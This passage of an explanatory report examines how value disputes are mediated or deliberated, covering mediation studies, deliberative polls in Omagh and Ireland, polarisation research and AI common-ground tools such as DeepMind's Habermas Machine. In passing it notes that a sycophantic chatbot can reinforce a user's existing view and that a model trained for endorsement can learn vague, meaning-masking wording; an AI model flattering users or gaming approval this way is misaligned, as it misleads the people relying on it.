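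Twelve of the 19 disputes ended in what Illes and colleagues call concrete agreements establishing new norms. Six ended in compromise and one in no agreement. In one of the twelve, a Russian family often had relatives to stay, and the children played noisily late into the evening. Their Dutch neighbours minded the lack of warning more than the noise. The Russian family agreed to tell them when visitors were coming, and the Dutch family agreed to say when the noise bothered them. The households changed how they acted on their values without having to care less about family or courtesy, and each could now predict what the other would do.

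Ruth and Daniel could use agreements like this whichever school they choose. Daniel might promise not to mock prayers, and Ruth not to tell the girl that her father is lost. They could agree to tell each other before taking her to a religious ceremony, or before answering a big question such as what happens after death. These rules would prevent many future quarrels, but Ruth and Daniel would still have to choose a school. The neighbours succeeded because they could act on both values in the same building on the same evening. Ana and Mark have to decide whether their mother's feeding tube stays in, and no rule about giving notice will let them both keep it and remove it. They could still agree on who sits with her, who speaks to the doctors and how they talk about each other to the rest of the family.

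Twelve out of 19 can't be treated as a success rate, because the mediators chose which cases to describe and may have preferred the ones they were proud of. One of the twelve outcomes was also a prediction about a mediation that hadn't finished. Few of the disputes were purely about values, and Illes and colleagues suggest that many may belong to a narrower type, conflicts over proper behaviour, which could be easier to settle than conflicts over belief. In a list of propositions attached to her 2021 thesis, Illes says that mediators can aim for a lasting resolution to disputes over sacred beliefs instead of just managing them. The interviews give some reason to hope so, but they include no follow-up to show which agreements lasted.

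### Warning people about court

Some of the Dutch mediators pressed the parties to settle by pointing out the cost of failure. Three had threatened to end the mediation, and one had warned of litigation. Research on taboo trade-offs suggests that this should backfire, since it pushes people to compromise a moral conviction to save money, but the mediators reported good results. Perhaps the threat gave people an excuse to settle without feeling that they had betrayed themselves, or perhaps the dispute had been about money from the start.

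In *The value of our values*, Illes (2021) tested such warnings in two experiments. In one, 101 Leiden students gave their opinion of Black Pete, a character in the Dutch Saint Nicholas festival traditionally played in blackface. Each student then imagined being a school principal who disagreed with a fellow principal about including him in the school's celebrations. A mediator warned some students that, without an agreement, a national board would decide and they would lose control of the outcome. Other students read that going to the board would cost their school money, and the rest got no warning. The warnings made no significant difference to how the students expected to behave. That may be partly because many of them weren't very attached to their position. One who wanted to keep Black Pete wrote that it didn't really matter if the character went.

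In the other experiment, 104 participants imagined taking a conflict from their own lives to a mediator. The mediator warned some that they would lose control of the outcome in court and others that court would cost them more. People warned about control were more motivated to mediate than people who got no warning, scoring 5.5 against 4.5 on a seven-point scale. Those warned about costs were less inclined to avoid confrontation, scoring 3.1 against 4.0. Illes doubts that this is always welcome, because avoiding a confrontation can keep a heated dispute from getting worse.

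The effect also depended on the parties' relative power. People facing someone more powerful, such as an employer, were much more motivated to mediate after the warning about control (5.9) than after the warning about costs (4.7). Among people facing an equal, the warning about costs seemed to work slightly better.

These results are too fragile to guide practice. Illes collected data from the group without a warning after collecting it from the other groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The experiments tested many outcomes and found few differences. Participants only imagined the mediation, and people who are motivated to keep talking may still not reach agreement. The warning was also misleading, since it said that the judge would decide without considering the participant's preferred outcome. Family judges normally hear what a parent wants, though they don't have to follow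 it.

The ethical problem with these warnings is clearer than their effect. If a warning works best on the weaker party, a mediator who wants a settlement has a reason to give it to that person alone, in a caucus. Illes notes that this raises concerns about equal treatment and transparency, because one party would return to the joint session frightened and the other wouldn't know why. Warning both parents together is better but can still favour one of them. If Eskerie was right that English judges tend to favour the more liberal upbringing, "a judge may decide this for you" would threaten Ruth and reassure Daniel. Both parents still need to know what will happen if they don't agree. The mediator can give them the same accurate information, including how uncertain it is, and should not suggest that a good parent would settle.

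### What happens to families afterwards

A 2014 study for the Maryland judiciary examined which mediator strategies work in child access cases, Maryland's term for disputes over custody and visits. Observers recorded what mediators did during real sessions, and the researchers compared this with the parents' attitudes and what happened in their cases. Broadly, mediators who reflected back what parents said and drew solutions out of them had better results than those who directed the discussion. This fits the idea of self-determination, but the strategies weren't assigned at random, so the same mediator may have listened more when parents were cooperative and directed more when they were hostile.

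In the 1980s, Robert Emery, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, and his colleagues randomly assigned 71 families who were heading to court over custody either to try mediation or to continue with litigation. About one in ten of the families assigned to mediation ended up before a judge, compared with roughly seven in ten of those assigned to litigation. Mediation took only about five hours on average.

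Emery and colleagues published a follow-up in 2001, twelve years after the families had settled their disputes. Among parents who didn't live with their children, about three in ten of those assigned to mediation saw them every week, compared with about one in ten of those assigned to litigation. More than half of the mediation group spoke to their children by phone every week, compared with around one in seven of the litigation group. The extra contact didn't lead to more conflict between the parents. Fathers who mediated were much more satisfied than fathers who litigated, while mothers in the two groups differed little. The families who mediated also changed their children's living arrangements more often, which the researchers took mostly as a sign of flexibility.

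Random assignment makes this unusually good evidence that a few hours of mediation can affect a family for a long time. But the sample was small and came from one place, in a period when courts usually gave custody to mothers, so fathers had more to gain from mediation than they might today.

The study also provides little evidence about disputes like Ruth and Daniel's. Custody disputes are largely about how much time each parent gets with a child, and parents can divide that time and adjust it as the child grows. Emery's team didn't separate quarrels over values from quarrels over time, so nobody can tell whether parents with incompatible moral frameworks did as well as the rest. If Ruth and Daniel resemble the families in the study, mediation might help them keep cooperating and change the plan when their daughter is older. Ana and Mark don't have a similar series of decisions to make about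 their mother's tube, and getting along better twelve years later wouldn't show that they had made the right choice.

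## What changes when citizens with different values deliberate

Researchers can rarely watch a couple work through a moral quarrel at home, but since the 1990s political scientists have brought together strangers who disagree, given them time to talk, and surveyed them before and after. A changed answer in such a survey can mean several things. Daniel might learn that the congregation's school teaches more science than he thought, decide that Ruth is more reasonable than he thought, or accept a different school, without caring any less about his daughter's freedom. His moral framework would change only if he came to value different things or to believe that what he values rests on a different authority.

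### How the forums work

A *deliberative poll* begins with a questionnaire sent to a random sample of the public. The organisers invite these people to an event, usually pay them to come, and send them balanced briefing papers in advance. At the event, participants talk in small, randomly mixed groups, each lightly moderated. Between discussions, they question a panel of experts who hold different views. Afterwards, the participants fill in the same questionnaire again, in confidence.

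Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) explain in *Deliberative Distortions* that nobody asks participants in a deliberative poll for a joint decision. Moderators also discourage shows of hands and announcements such as "I prefer Policy X", and encourage people to discuss what each policy would do and whether that would be good. The group, which includes two of the method's creators, Robert Luskin and James Fishkin, expects deliberation to bring people's opinions on policy closer to those they would hold, given their own values and interests, with unlimited information and reflection. On this theory, a poll could succeed completely without changing anyone's values.

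A *citizens' assembly* also uses random selection, briefings, experts and moderated groups, but it usually meets over several weekends and ends with a vote on recommendations. Scholars call both kinds of forum minipublics.

### Catholic and Protestant parents in Omagh

The closest match to Ruth and Daniel's dispute comes from Northern Ireland, where most Catholic and Protestant children attend separate schools. In *Deliberating across Deep Divides*, Luskin, O'Flynn and colleagues (2014) examined a deliberative poll on schooling in the Omagh area, where a bomb killed 29 people in 1998. Stanford University's *Deliberative Polling on Education Policy in Omagh, Northern Ireland* calls this the first deliberative poll in a deeply divided society. According to Newcastle University's *Informing Education Policy in Northern Ireland*, 565 parents answered the first questionnaire, 250 said they were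 willing to take part, and 127 attended in January 2007.

They discussed the curriculum, the ages at which children change schools, and how far schools should cooperate, including across the religious divide. The table gives some results from ARK's *A Deliberative Poll on Education* (2018), which includes answers that 121 parents gave after the event.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Knew how many subjects schools must offer 14-year-olds | 21% | 74% |
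| Wanted to keep all existing types of school | 60% | 43% |
| Wanted schools to partner with the closest school, across denominations | 60% | 72% |
| Wanted pupils to spend time in mixed classes | 79% | 80% |
| Wanted more religiously integrated schools | 72% | 69% |
| Catholics who thought Protestants were open to reason | 33% | 56% |
| Protestants who thought Catholics were open to reason | 37% | 46% |

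The parents' knowledge changed most. Across seven factual questions, the average share of correct answers rose from about 22% to 50%. Policy opinions moved by more than ten points on some questions and hardly at all on others. Opinions hardly moved on the two proposals most directly about mixing children, which most parents had supported from the start.

Parents also came to trust the other community more. The share of Catholics who considered Protestants trustworthy rose from 49% to 58%, and the share of Protestants who said the same of Catholics rose from 47% to 62%. Favourable views increased less. Among all the parents, they rose from 54% to 55% for Protestants and from 54% to 59% for Catholics. So Ruth might come to believe that Daniel argues in good faith without liking him any more than before.

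These figures need some caution. Only about 41 Protestants answered the second questionnaire, so a nine-point rise among them represents about four people. ARK labels the knowledge scores, but not the other results, as covering participants only. If the other results compare all 565 parents with the 121, some of the apparent change may come from who attended. Newcastle University, describing its own project's achievements, mentions no control group of parents who answered both questionnaires without attending.

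ARK reports no measure of the parents' religious or moral values, so the results don't show whether any changed. They didn't need to change, since a Catholic mother could support shared sports facilities and still send her son to a Catholic school. Omagh later planned a single campus for six schools of different denominations. Ruth and Daniel can't copy that solution with one child.

People may also change their minds less on questions closer to their identity. *What Happens When Mini-Publics Are Held in a Deeply Divided Place* compared two forums in Northern Ireland, one on social policy and one on whether the region should remain in the United Kingdom. Participants in the forum on the region's future rated the quality of their discussion higher, which surprised the researchers, but significantly fewer of them reported changing their opinions. Ruth and Daniel could likewise have an excellent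 conversation about God without either changing their mind.

### The Irish assembly on abortion

In 1983 Irish voters approved a constitutional clause that gave a pregnant woman and the fetus an equal right to life, which ruled out nearly all abortions. In 2016 the government set up a Citizens' Assembly of 99 randomly selected citizens and a chair, the judge Mary Laffoy. The organisers matched the members to the population by age, sex, class and region, but not by their views on abortion. Over five weekends the members heard from doctors, lawyers, ethicists and campaigners on both sides, and discussed the issue at tables with facilitators.

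The members voted by secret ballot in April 2017. In the first ballot, 87% said the clause should not stay as it was. In a later ballot, 64% favoured allowing abortion for any reason, though most of them wanted a time limit. A parliamentary committee considered the recommendations, and in May 2018, 66% of voters in a referendum chose to replace the clause.

The votes settled what the law would be, but a third of voters had opposed the change, and losing gave them no reason to think abortion was right. Some people who disapproved of abortion may have voted for the change because they thought a ban didn't belong in the constitution, or because of cases such as rape. The totals don't distinguish these voters from people who had changed their values or people who had never supported the ban. *Measuring Epistemic Deliberation on Polarized Issues* (Suiter, Farrell and colleagues, 2022) compared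 the quality of debate in the Assembly with that in the parliamentary committee, but the quality of debate doesn't show whether anyone's values changed.

Ireland settled the question by voting because most people accepted that a referendum could decide the law. Ana might accept that and still deny that a vote can decide whether to feed her mother.

### Agreeing on what counts

Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, argue that people can keep their different values, beliefs and preferences and still reach agreement at a higher level. They call this *meta-consensus* and distinguish three forms:

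- *Normative* meta-consensus is agreement that the values in dispute are legitimate. Ruth accepts that a child's freedom matters, and Daniel accepts that passing on a faith matters, though neither changes which comes first.
- *Epistemic* meta-consensus is agreement that the disputed factual beliefs are credible. Ana and Mark might disagree about whether their mother feels distress, but both accept that the medical evidence leaves room for either belief.
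- *Preference* meta-consensus is agreement on which options are open and what the choice between them involves. Ruth and Daniel agree that there are three realistic schools, and that how much religion each one teaches is what divides them.

Meta-consensus can make discussion easier, though unlike an overlapping consensus, it doesn't give the parties a shared principle to act on. *Translocal Deliberation* (Todd, McEvoy and Deane, 2026) describes "deliberative cafés" on both sides of the Irish border, where people discussed the island's constitutional future. Participants agreed on criteria for judging the possible outcomes and used them, though they still disagreed about which outcome they wanted.

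Dryzek and Niemeyer warn that the content of a meta-consensus, and the way people reach it, need close attention. In the school dispute, for example, a facilitator might ask Ruth to accept that "faith and freedom are both important values for parents to balance". This sounds like meta-consensus, but it contradicts her claim that duty isn't something parents may balance. She could more easily agree that Daniel's concern is serious and that he is not being selfish.

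### Measuring whether choices fit considerations

*The Ends of Deliberation* (Niemeyer and Dryzek, 2007) proposed judging deliberation partly by whether people's disagreements about what to do match their disagreements about what matters. *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a score, the Deliberative Reason Index, and applied it to 19 forums.

Each participant sorts 20 to 40 statements about the issue from "most agree" to "most disagree", then ranks a handful of options. For every pair of participants, the researchers calculate how closely the two sortings match (*c*) and how closely the two rankings match (*p*). Both numbers run from −1 for exact opposites to 1 for a perfect match. Ideally, *c* and *p* are equal, which means the two people disagree about what to do as much as about what matters. The pair's distance from this ideal is |*c* − *p*|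 / √2, and a group scores higher when these distances are smaller.

Suppose Ruth and Daniel largely agree on the statements (*c* = 0.6) but rank the schools in nearly opposite orders (*p* = −0.6). Their distance is 1.2 / √2, or about 0.85. After talking, they might find that they had misunderstood the schools and rank them similarly, so that *p* rises to 0.6. Or they might discover that they had been using the same words to mean different things, so that *c* falls to −0.6. Either change reduces the distance to zero. The second change doesn't bring them closer to agreeing about schools, but they now know why they disagree.

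The first kind of change happened in Far North Queensland, where twelve citizens spent four days discussing a rough road through the Daintree rainforest. They could recommend closing it, sealing it with bitumen, or one of three options in between. Beforehand they agreed fairly well on the considerations but not on what to do with the road. Niemeyer and colleagues blame this disagreement on misleading claims by both environmental and development interests. By the end the citizens largely agreed on what to do as well, and the group's score rose from −0.07 to 0.49.

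Scores rose in 16 of the 19 forums, but only 11 of the increases were statistically significant at the 5% level. The average gain was about 0.11 on a scale that in practice runs mostly from 0 to 1. In a Swedish study with a comparison group, scores rose by 0.19 and 0.24 in two deliberating groups and fell by 0.12 among people who only answered the questionnaires.

The best predictor of a gain was whether participants worked out their own rules for the conversation before discussing the issue. Groups that did this improved more than groups whose organisers gave them rules or skipped this step. Longer forums did no better. Most of these comparisons are between forums on different topics, so other differences could explain some of the pattern. Still, Ruth and Daniel would lose little by agreeing on rules for their discussion before they start.

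The index can't show whether anyone's values changed, because the statements mix values with facts. In Queensland they included both "No development should be permitted in World Heritage areas" and a claim that erosion was damaging coral reefs. The index also compares people with one another, so it doesn't test whether each person's choice follows from that person's own values. For example, two parents who wanted the same things from a school would get a perfect score even if they both picked one that provided none of those things.

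### When discussion makes people more extreme

Sunstein's *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999) collected evidence that discussion often pushes people further in the direction they already leaned. In an early experiment, groups of management students considered dilemmas such as whether someone should leave a secure job for a new company that might fail. Twelve of the thirteen groups reached riskier joint decisions than their members had first favoured. When students gave their private opinions afterwards, 39% had moved towards risk and 16% towards caution.

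Sunstein's two main explanations are that people adjust their views to stand well with the group, and that a group that leans one way hears more arguments for that side. If Ruth discusses the school only with friends from her congregation, she may hear ten new reasons to choose it and none against. In *When Deliberation Produces Extremism*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010) had self-described liberals and conservatives talk with others on their own side. Both groups' views became more extreme and more uniform, even in anonymous statements, which suggests that people weren't just trying to please each other.

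Defenders of deliberative polls reply that mixed groups, balanced papers and moderation prevent discussion from pushing groups towards extremes. Luskin and colleagues' 2022 analysis covered 372 small groups in 21 polls, not including Omagh. Each group's average opinion on an issue moved towards the nearer extreme in 45% of 2,601 cases, slightly less often than chance would predict. People did change their minds, by an average of about a fifth of the scale, but not mainly in the direction they already leaned. Nor did groups generally move towards the views of their male, richer or better-educated members.

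The analysis can't show which feature of the polls was responsible for the result, since they all used much the same design. Sunstein accepts that deliberative polls don't polarise people systematically, but he thinks much of the data still fits his hypothesis, because on many issues people came to hold their existing opinions more strongly. On other issues they moved the opposite way. In one American poll, for example, support for making divorce harder rose from 36% to 57%. He also warns that on moral questions, people who hear opposing views may become surer of their own.

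Ruth and Daniel start on opposite sides, so they have no shared leaning for discussion to exaggerate. The danger is that each will talk separately with like-minded friends, who could push them further toward the view they already hold. A sycophantic chatbot could have the same effect, since it adds arguments for whichever view the user brought.

### Two people instead of a hundred

A couple can write a fair briefing and question a teacher together, but much of what makes these forums work depends on having many participants. The Irish Assembly could end an argument by counting ballots, and the Habermas Machine also depends on a vote. Ana and Mark can't settle a disagreement this way because their vote would be tied.

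A random sample also includes people between the two sides. In a group of ten, Ruth might meet a devout mother who chose a secular school and doesn't regret it, and Daniel might meet an atheist whose son is happy at a church school. At home, each hears the opposing case only from the person they are arguing with. They could arrange to meet such parents, but whoever chose the parents would influence what Ruth and Daniel heard.

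Couples also lack anonymity. An Omagh parent could change an answer on the second questionnaire without anyone else at the table knowing. If Daniel tells Ruth that he now feels less strongly about the public school, she may treat it as a concession and ask for another, so he has a reason to hide his change of mind. An adviser could collect their answers privately, but because there are only two of them, each could work out the other's answers from any summary.

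Ruth and Daniel are also deciding for their own home, whereas most forums advise on rules for other people. Niemeyer and colleagues found that on highly complex issues, forums with more direct influence over the decision tended to reason less well, perhaps because participants started manoeuvring for the result they wanted. In one forum on climate change, the firmest sceptics left once they saw that their views wouldn't prevail, and the group's score then improved.

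The Omagh parents went home after one day, and most never had to settle anything with the people they had met. Ruth and Daniel will still be living together the next day, whether or not they have chosen a school. They therefore have far more time than any assembly gets, but anything either of them says in the discussion can come up again in their next quarrel.

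## AI systems that draft statements of common ground

A language model can write Ruth and Daniel a *common-ground statement*, a text that people with different views can all endorse. The best-known system for this is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher known for his theory of how people reach agreement by exchanging reasons.

### How the Habermas Machine works

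Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the system on small groups, usually of five people, who considered questions of British public policy online. A round on one question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, took about 15 minutes:

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, typically about 65 words, with reasons.
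2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements of what the group has in common.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each person would rank the 16 drafts, judging by the opinion that person wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce a few winners.
5. The participants rank these winners themselves, and the same voting rule selects the group's favourite.
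6. Each person privately criticises the favourite. The system drafts new statements that take the criticisms into account, and the participants rank those too.
7. The participants choose between the best original statement and the best revision.

Nobody speaks to anyone else. The system acts like a mediator who holds a caucus with each person and then returns with a proposal.

The voting rule, called the Schulze method, compares the drafts two at a time. One draft beats another if more people rank it higher. When the wins run in a circle, as in Sen's paradox, the method rates each chain of wins by its narrowest win and favours the draft with the stronger chain. DeepMind chose a rule of this type partly because near-identical drafts don't split the vote under it.

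### The 2022 version

An earlier system combined scores instead of rankings. In Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, a model predicted a number for how much each person would agree with each draft. A *social welfare function* then turned these numbers into one score for the group:

W = [ (u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n ]^(1/(1−α))

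Here u₁ to uₙ are the predicted scores of the n people, and α sets how much W favours the least satisfied person. When α is 0, W is the ordinary average, the utilitarian choice. As α rises, low scores count for more, and in the limit only the lowest score matters. Bakker's team called this limit Rawlsian. At α = 1 the formula is undefined, so the geometric mean replaces it, which ranks the options in the same order as Nash's product.

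Ruth and Daniel's ratings of two schools show how much can depend on α. They rated the congregation's day school (C) at 9 and 1, and the public school with optional religious lessons (D) at 4 and 4. D scores 4 whatever α is. C scores 5 when α is 0, 4 when α is 0.5, and less as α rises further, so the higher score switches from C to D as α rises past 0.5.

Bakker and colleagues selected written statements by either the average or the lowest score, and the choice made no reliable difference to people's average agreement or to the agreement of the strongest dissenter. They noted that choosing by the average had already raised the lowest ratings. A likely reason is that a writer can soften a sentence until the unhappiest reader accepts it, without losing much support from the others. A couple choosing a school can't adjust the school in this way, so this result doesn't show that the choice of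 rule is harmless for them.

About half the rounds began with people on both sides of the question. In 40.8% of those rounds, everyone in the group agreed at least somewhat with at least one of the system's statements. The researchers also secretly left some people's opinions out of the drafting. Those people's agreement with the result was about half a point lower than the others' on a seven-point scale, which shows that the system was using what people wrote. But the gap is small, which suggests that much of a statement's appeal came from wording that most people would have accepted anyway.

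Members of the DeepMind team give a reason for the later switch to rankings in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). They object that adding up scores compares strength of feeling between people and may reward exaggeration. The same objections apply to the parents' school ratings.

### What the experiments found

The 2024 research involved 5,734 people in the UK. In the best-known comparison, participants saw one statement from the machine and one from a human mediator, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The researchers chose each mediator at random from a group of six participants, trained them to write group statements, and offered them a generous bonus for each one the group preferred. So the result doesn't show that the machine would beat an experienced family mediator, for whom writing a hundred-word summary is a small part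 of the job.

The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found them clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in whether the two kinds of statement summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

Criticism improved the statements. Across three sets of groups, people preferred the revised version to the original 64% to 68% of the time. To test whether they liked it only because it came later and they had put work into it, Tessler and colleagues ran a further experiment in which some revisions ignored the criticisms. People ranked those revisions lower.

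Groups also became less divided. The researchers scored each group by subtracting the share of members on one side of the question from the share on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60. Scores rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the proportion whose members all leaned the same way rose from 23% to 39%. Scores didn't change in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. But an exploratory analysis found similar movement in rounds where the human mediator's statement had won, so the procedure may have caused the change rather than the AI.

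Participants reported no change of view in 60% of rounds, yet in 67% they said the final statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. So in at least a quarter of rounds, people who reported no change of view still thought the group's statement expressed it better than their own words had. The machine may often have produced better wording for what they already believed.

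The researchers also checked whether the statements favoured the majority. They used software to place each text on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with the question, then estimated how much each side's opinions had influenced the statement. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the criticisms, this rose to 0.36, more than their share of the group. However, people's opinions shifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%.

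A final test used 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who met online for an hour a week for three weeks. Their opinions shifted in a common direction on five of nine questions, including prison numbers and the minimum wage. They didn't shift at all on Brexit. Ruth and Daniel's quarrel over God is probably more like the dispute over Brexit than the one over the minimum wage.

Nobody in any of these experiments had to act on a statement, and endorsing a text about schools is much easier than enrolling a child in one. Tessler and colleagues are explicit about this limit in their 2026 discussion. They define common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they don't deeply believe it, and they regard the machine's output as a proposal for people to revise or reject.

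### With two people, every vote is unanimous or tied

The smallest groups in these experiments had more than two members, and the voting rule works very differently for a couple. Suppose the machine drafts four statements for Ruth and Daniel, and they rank them like this:

| Draft | Ruth | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| W: "Our daughter should grow up in the faith, and her school should support that." | 1st | 4th |
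| X: "Our daughter should know the faith and be free to make up her own mind." | 2nd | 2nd |
| Y: "Our daughter should meet many beliefs before she commits to any." | 4th | 1st |
| Z: "Parents should make big decisions together." | 3rd | 3rd |

Both prefer X to Z, so X beats Z by two votes to none. The other five contests are tied at one vote each. This eliminates Z and leaves W, X and Y tied. X gets no advantage over W and Y from being everyone's second choice.

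The same thing happens with any set of drafts, provided neither parent ranks two of them equally:

1. Each contest has two voters, so it ends 2–0 or 1–1.
2. The 2–0 wins can't run in a circle. If both parents prefer W to X and X to Y, both prefer W to Y. Looking at chains of wins therefore adds nothing to the direct contests.
3. So the rule removes every draft that both parents like less than some other draft, and leaves all the rest tied.
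4. Ruth likes no draft better than her favourite, so nothing can beat it 2–0, and the same goes for Daniel's. Unless they share a favourite, at least two drafts always survive.

The number of drafts that survive depends on how much the parents' rankings differ. If they rank 16 drafts in exactly opposite orders, all 16 survive. If their rankings are unrelated, the average number that survive is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/16, or about 3.4.

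Which surviving draft is chosen then depends on how the system breaks ties. If it picks one at random, the drafting model has more influence than either parent, because if ten surviving drafts lean towards Daniel and two towards Ruth, the system will probably pick one that leans towards Daniel. If it picks a parent at random and takes that parent's favourite, the result is W or Y, never X. If it looks at the lower of the two parents' rankings for each draft and chooses the draft where that ranking is best, X wins, but this is a version of the minimum rule, which has a moral view built in. Adding up predicted scores would mean comparing the parents' feelings, which DeepMind switched to rankings to avoid. Anyone who builds a version for couples has to choose one of these methods, and should tell the couple which.

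A third voter would end the deadlock. If a grandmother put X first, X would beat W and Y by two votes to one. But she doesn't share the decision, and whoever invited her could probably guess how she would vote.

This weakens the predicted vote, which, according to the 2026 discussion, contributed more than anything else to statements that people in larger groups strongly endorsed. For a couple, the vote can only rule out drafts that both people would like less than another on the list. That is still useful, but two people can do it themselves by reading four or five drafts, without having to trust a model's prediction of what Ruth thinks. Private opinions, several drafts and a round of criticism all work as well for two people as for five.

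Two of the published results also don't apply to a couple. Neither parent is in a minority, so the finding that criticism gives minorities extra weight doesn't show which of them would gain. The measure of division doesn't work either, because two people on opposite sides score 0, and the score can't rise unless one of them gives up their side.

### Is agreement the right goal?

Some philosophers and political theorists think the machine has the wrong aim. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that DeepMind misread Habermas. On his reading, Habermas thinks people must be open to agreement if they are to reason with one another and not merely try to win, but they can be open to it and still disagree at the end. In a 2022 article, Habermas called consensus "unattainable". The machine has to produce an agreed text, so a group can't finish by concluding that its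 positions are irreconcilable. Palomo Hernández also objects that participants never argue with each other. They write and rate texts alone, and any change in their views comes from reading what an algorithm predicted they would accept.

Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but sees problems with the kind of agreement a consensus generator produces and with how well it includes different moralities. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, summarises Volpe's worry as a loss of autonomy when people can't contest how a text represents them. Participants in DeepMind's experiments could criticise a draft, which partly addresses this worry, but they couldn't veto it or find out whose opinion a particular phrase was based on.

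The technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra, in BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, asks whether the machine simply finds "a linguistic compromise" without addressing the underlying tensions. He notes that the experiments didn't measure whether people came to respect or trust one another. DeepMind's team replied in part that participants said they had learned about other views and almost never felt pressured to adopt one. This is somewhat reassuring, but couples need to trust each other more than strangers do.

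Palomo Hernández's charge that the machine can't end in disagreement seems too strong, because a statement can describe a disagreement in a way both sides endorse. Tessler and colleagues suggest the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". The charge has more force against the training, since DeepMind trained the machine on what participants rated and ranked highly. It would learn to record disagreements only if people happened to like statements that did. Palomo Hernández also calls the system's idea of fairness utilitarian, which fits the 2022 version better than the one that counts rankings.

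The 2026 discussion acknowledges three ways the process can be unfair. The voting rule may be unfair, as it could be for a couple if the tie-break is badly chosen. The model that predicts rankings may be less accurate for some people, such as those who write in non-standard English. Or the drafts may give one side little to choose from, since the 2024 system did nothing to vary them except avoid exact duplicates. The second and third problems could easily arise for Ruth. If few people in the training data reasoned from religious duty, the system might predict that she would be content with "faith is important to our family" and never draft anything closer to what she believes. DeepMind's team proposes showing people the predictions so that they can correct them.

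They also admit that the system treats the opinions people give as sincere. People might therefore gain by exaggerating their opinions, as they can when rating schools, though how often this would work is an open question. The experiments gave people little reason to try it.

### Agreeable or specific

Two systems from 2026 suggest what happens when a writer aims for broad support. In *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) asked 44 university students to write policies on the minimum wage and on hiring foreign workers. An AI had earlier interviewed 90 people, and a model predicted how they would respond to each version of a policy. Students could revise as often as they liked, and those whose proposals won the most support earned a bonus. Half the students could click on an interviewee to hear that person's reasons in their own voice, while the other half saw only how predicted support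 changed.

Predicted support was about the same for both halves of the students, at 70% to 75%. But those who heard the reasons wrote statements that acknowledged opposing views more often, scoring 0.59 against 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. One student who had not heard the reasons admitted to adding words that "mask the meaning of the statement itself". The sample is small, and a model predicted the support. Its predictions had matched the interviewees' stated positions 82% of the time. Even so, some students raised predicted support by being vague, and a language model trained to win endorsement could learn to do the same.

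*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) goes further and has AI agents take part in place of people. Each user's agent interviews them and keeps notes on their views, then writes opinions, drafts statements and ranks other agents' drafts while the user is away. The researchers compared ten ways of producing a final statement on ten topics. The platform's own method, which uses the Schulze rule, produced the statements that users' agents would be most likely to recognise as their own. However, two AI judges rated these statements 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them, compared with 3.9 and 2.9 for statements from a single model that the researchers had told to be specific.

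Low and colleagues conclude that the two aims conflict, because naming a deadline or a responsible person gives someone a reason to object. Their evidence is mixed. When judged on how well they represented the agents, the specific statements had a 26% win rate against a plain summary with one judge and 87% with the other. Both judges' ratings were also predictions of what the agents would think, and the agents' views were themselves predictions of what people would think.

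Results from the platform give couples a clearer reason not to send agents in their place. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes resembled one another more than opinions written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. An agent speaking for Ruth could easily give the model's default answer about schools and add a mention of her faith. She could correct it, but only 8 of the platform's 91 users with hosted agents had ever revised an opinion.

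### A statement that fits every school

Suppose the machine gives Ruth and Daniel this text: "We want our daughter to know her family's faith, to feel free to question it and to be happy at school. We will choose a school that respects us both." Each could sincerely rate it 6 out of 7, and it would count as a success by the measures in DeepMind's experiments.

If each parent were asked separately which schools the statement rules out, Ruth might name the public school, because their daughter wouldn't get to know the faith there. Daniel might name the congregation's school, because she wouldn't feel free to question anything. Each has endorsed a statement that, as they read it, settles the argument in their favour. They may not discover that they read it differently until one of them fills in the form.

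The text is of some use. Ruth may be relieved to read that Daniel wants their daughter to know the faith at all, and both could use it to rule out a school that punishes doubt or mocks religion. But it doesn't settle the choice between the schools they are quarrelling about, and its friendly tone makes that easy to miss. Parents who think they have settled the matter may stop looking for a real solution.

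A more useful draft would include the disagreement: "We want our daughter to know the faith and be free to question it. We disagree about whether Ruth's duty to God decides which school she attends. The choice is between the congregation's day school and the public school across town, and we need to make it by 1 March." Zaghouani similarly proposes requiring every draft to include a "tension" line that names the unresolved value conflicts. Both parents could endorse this version too, since every sentence in it is true. But they might still rank the warmer one higher, so an adviser shouldn't leave the tension line to a vote. The adviser can also ask both parents which schools the text rules out before they sign anything.

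For Ana and Mark, a vague statement could do serious harm. Both would endorse "Our mother should be treated with dignity and should not suffer," but Ana thinks dignity requires feeding her, and Mark thinks it requires letting her go. Bakker and colleagues warned in 2022 that someone could present a consensus statement as unanimous when it isn't, or use one to justify actions that nobody had approved. If a doctor read the siblings' statement as consent to withdraw the tube, Ana would have helped authorise what she considers a killing by agreeing that her mother deserves dignity. Any statement they give the hospital should specify whether the tube stays in, or record that they haven't agreed.

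## AI mediators and coaches between two people

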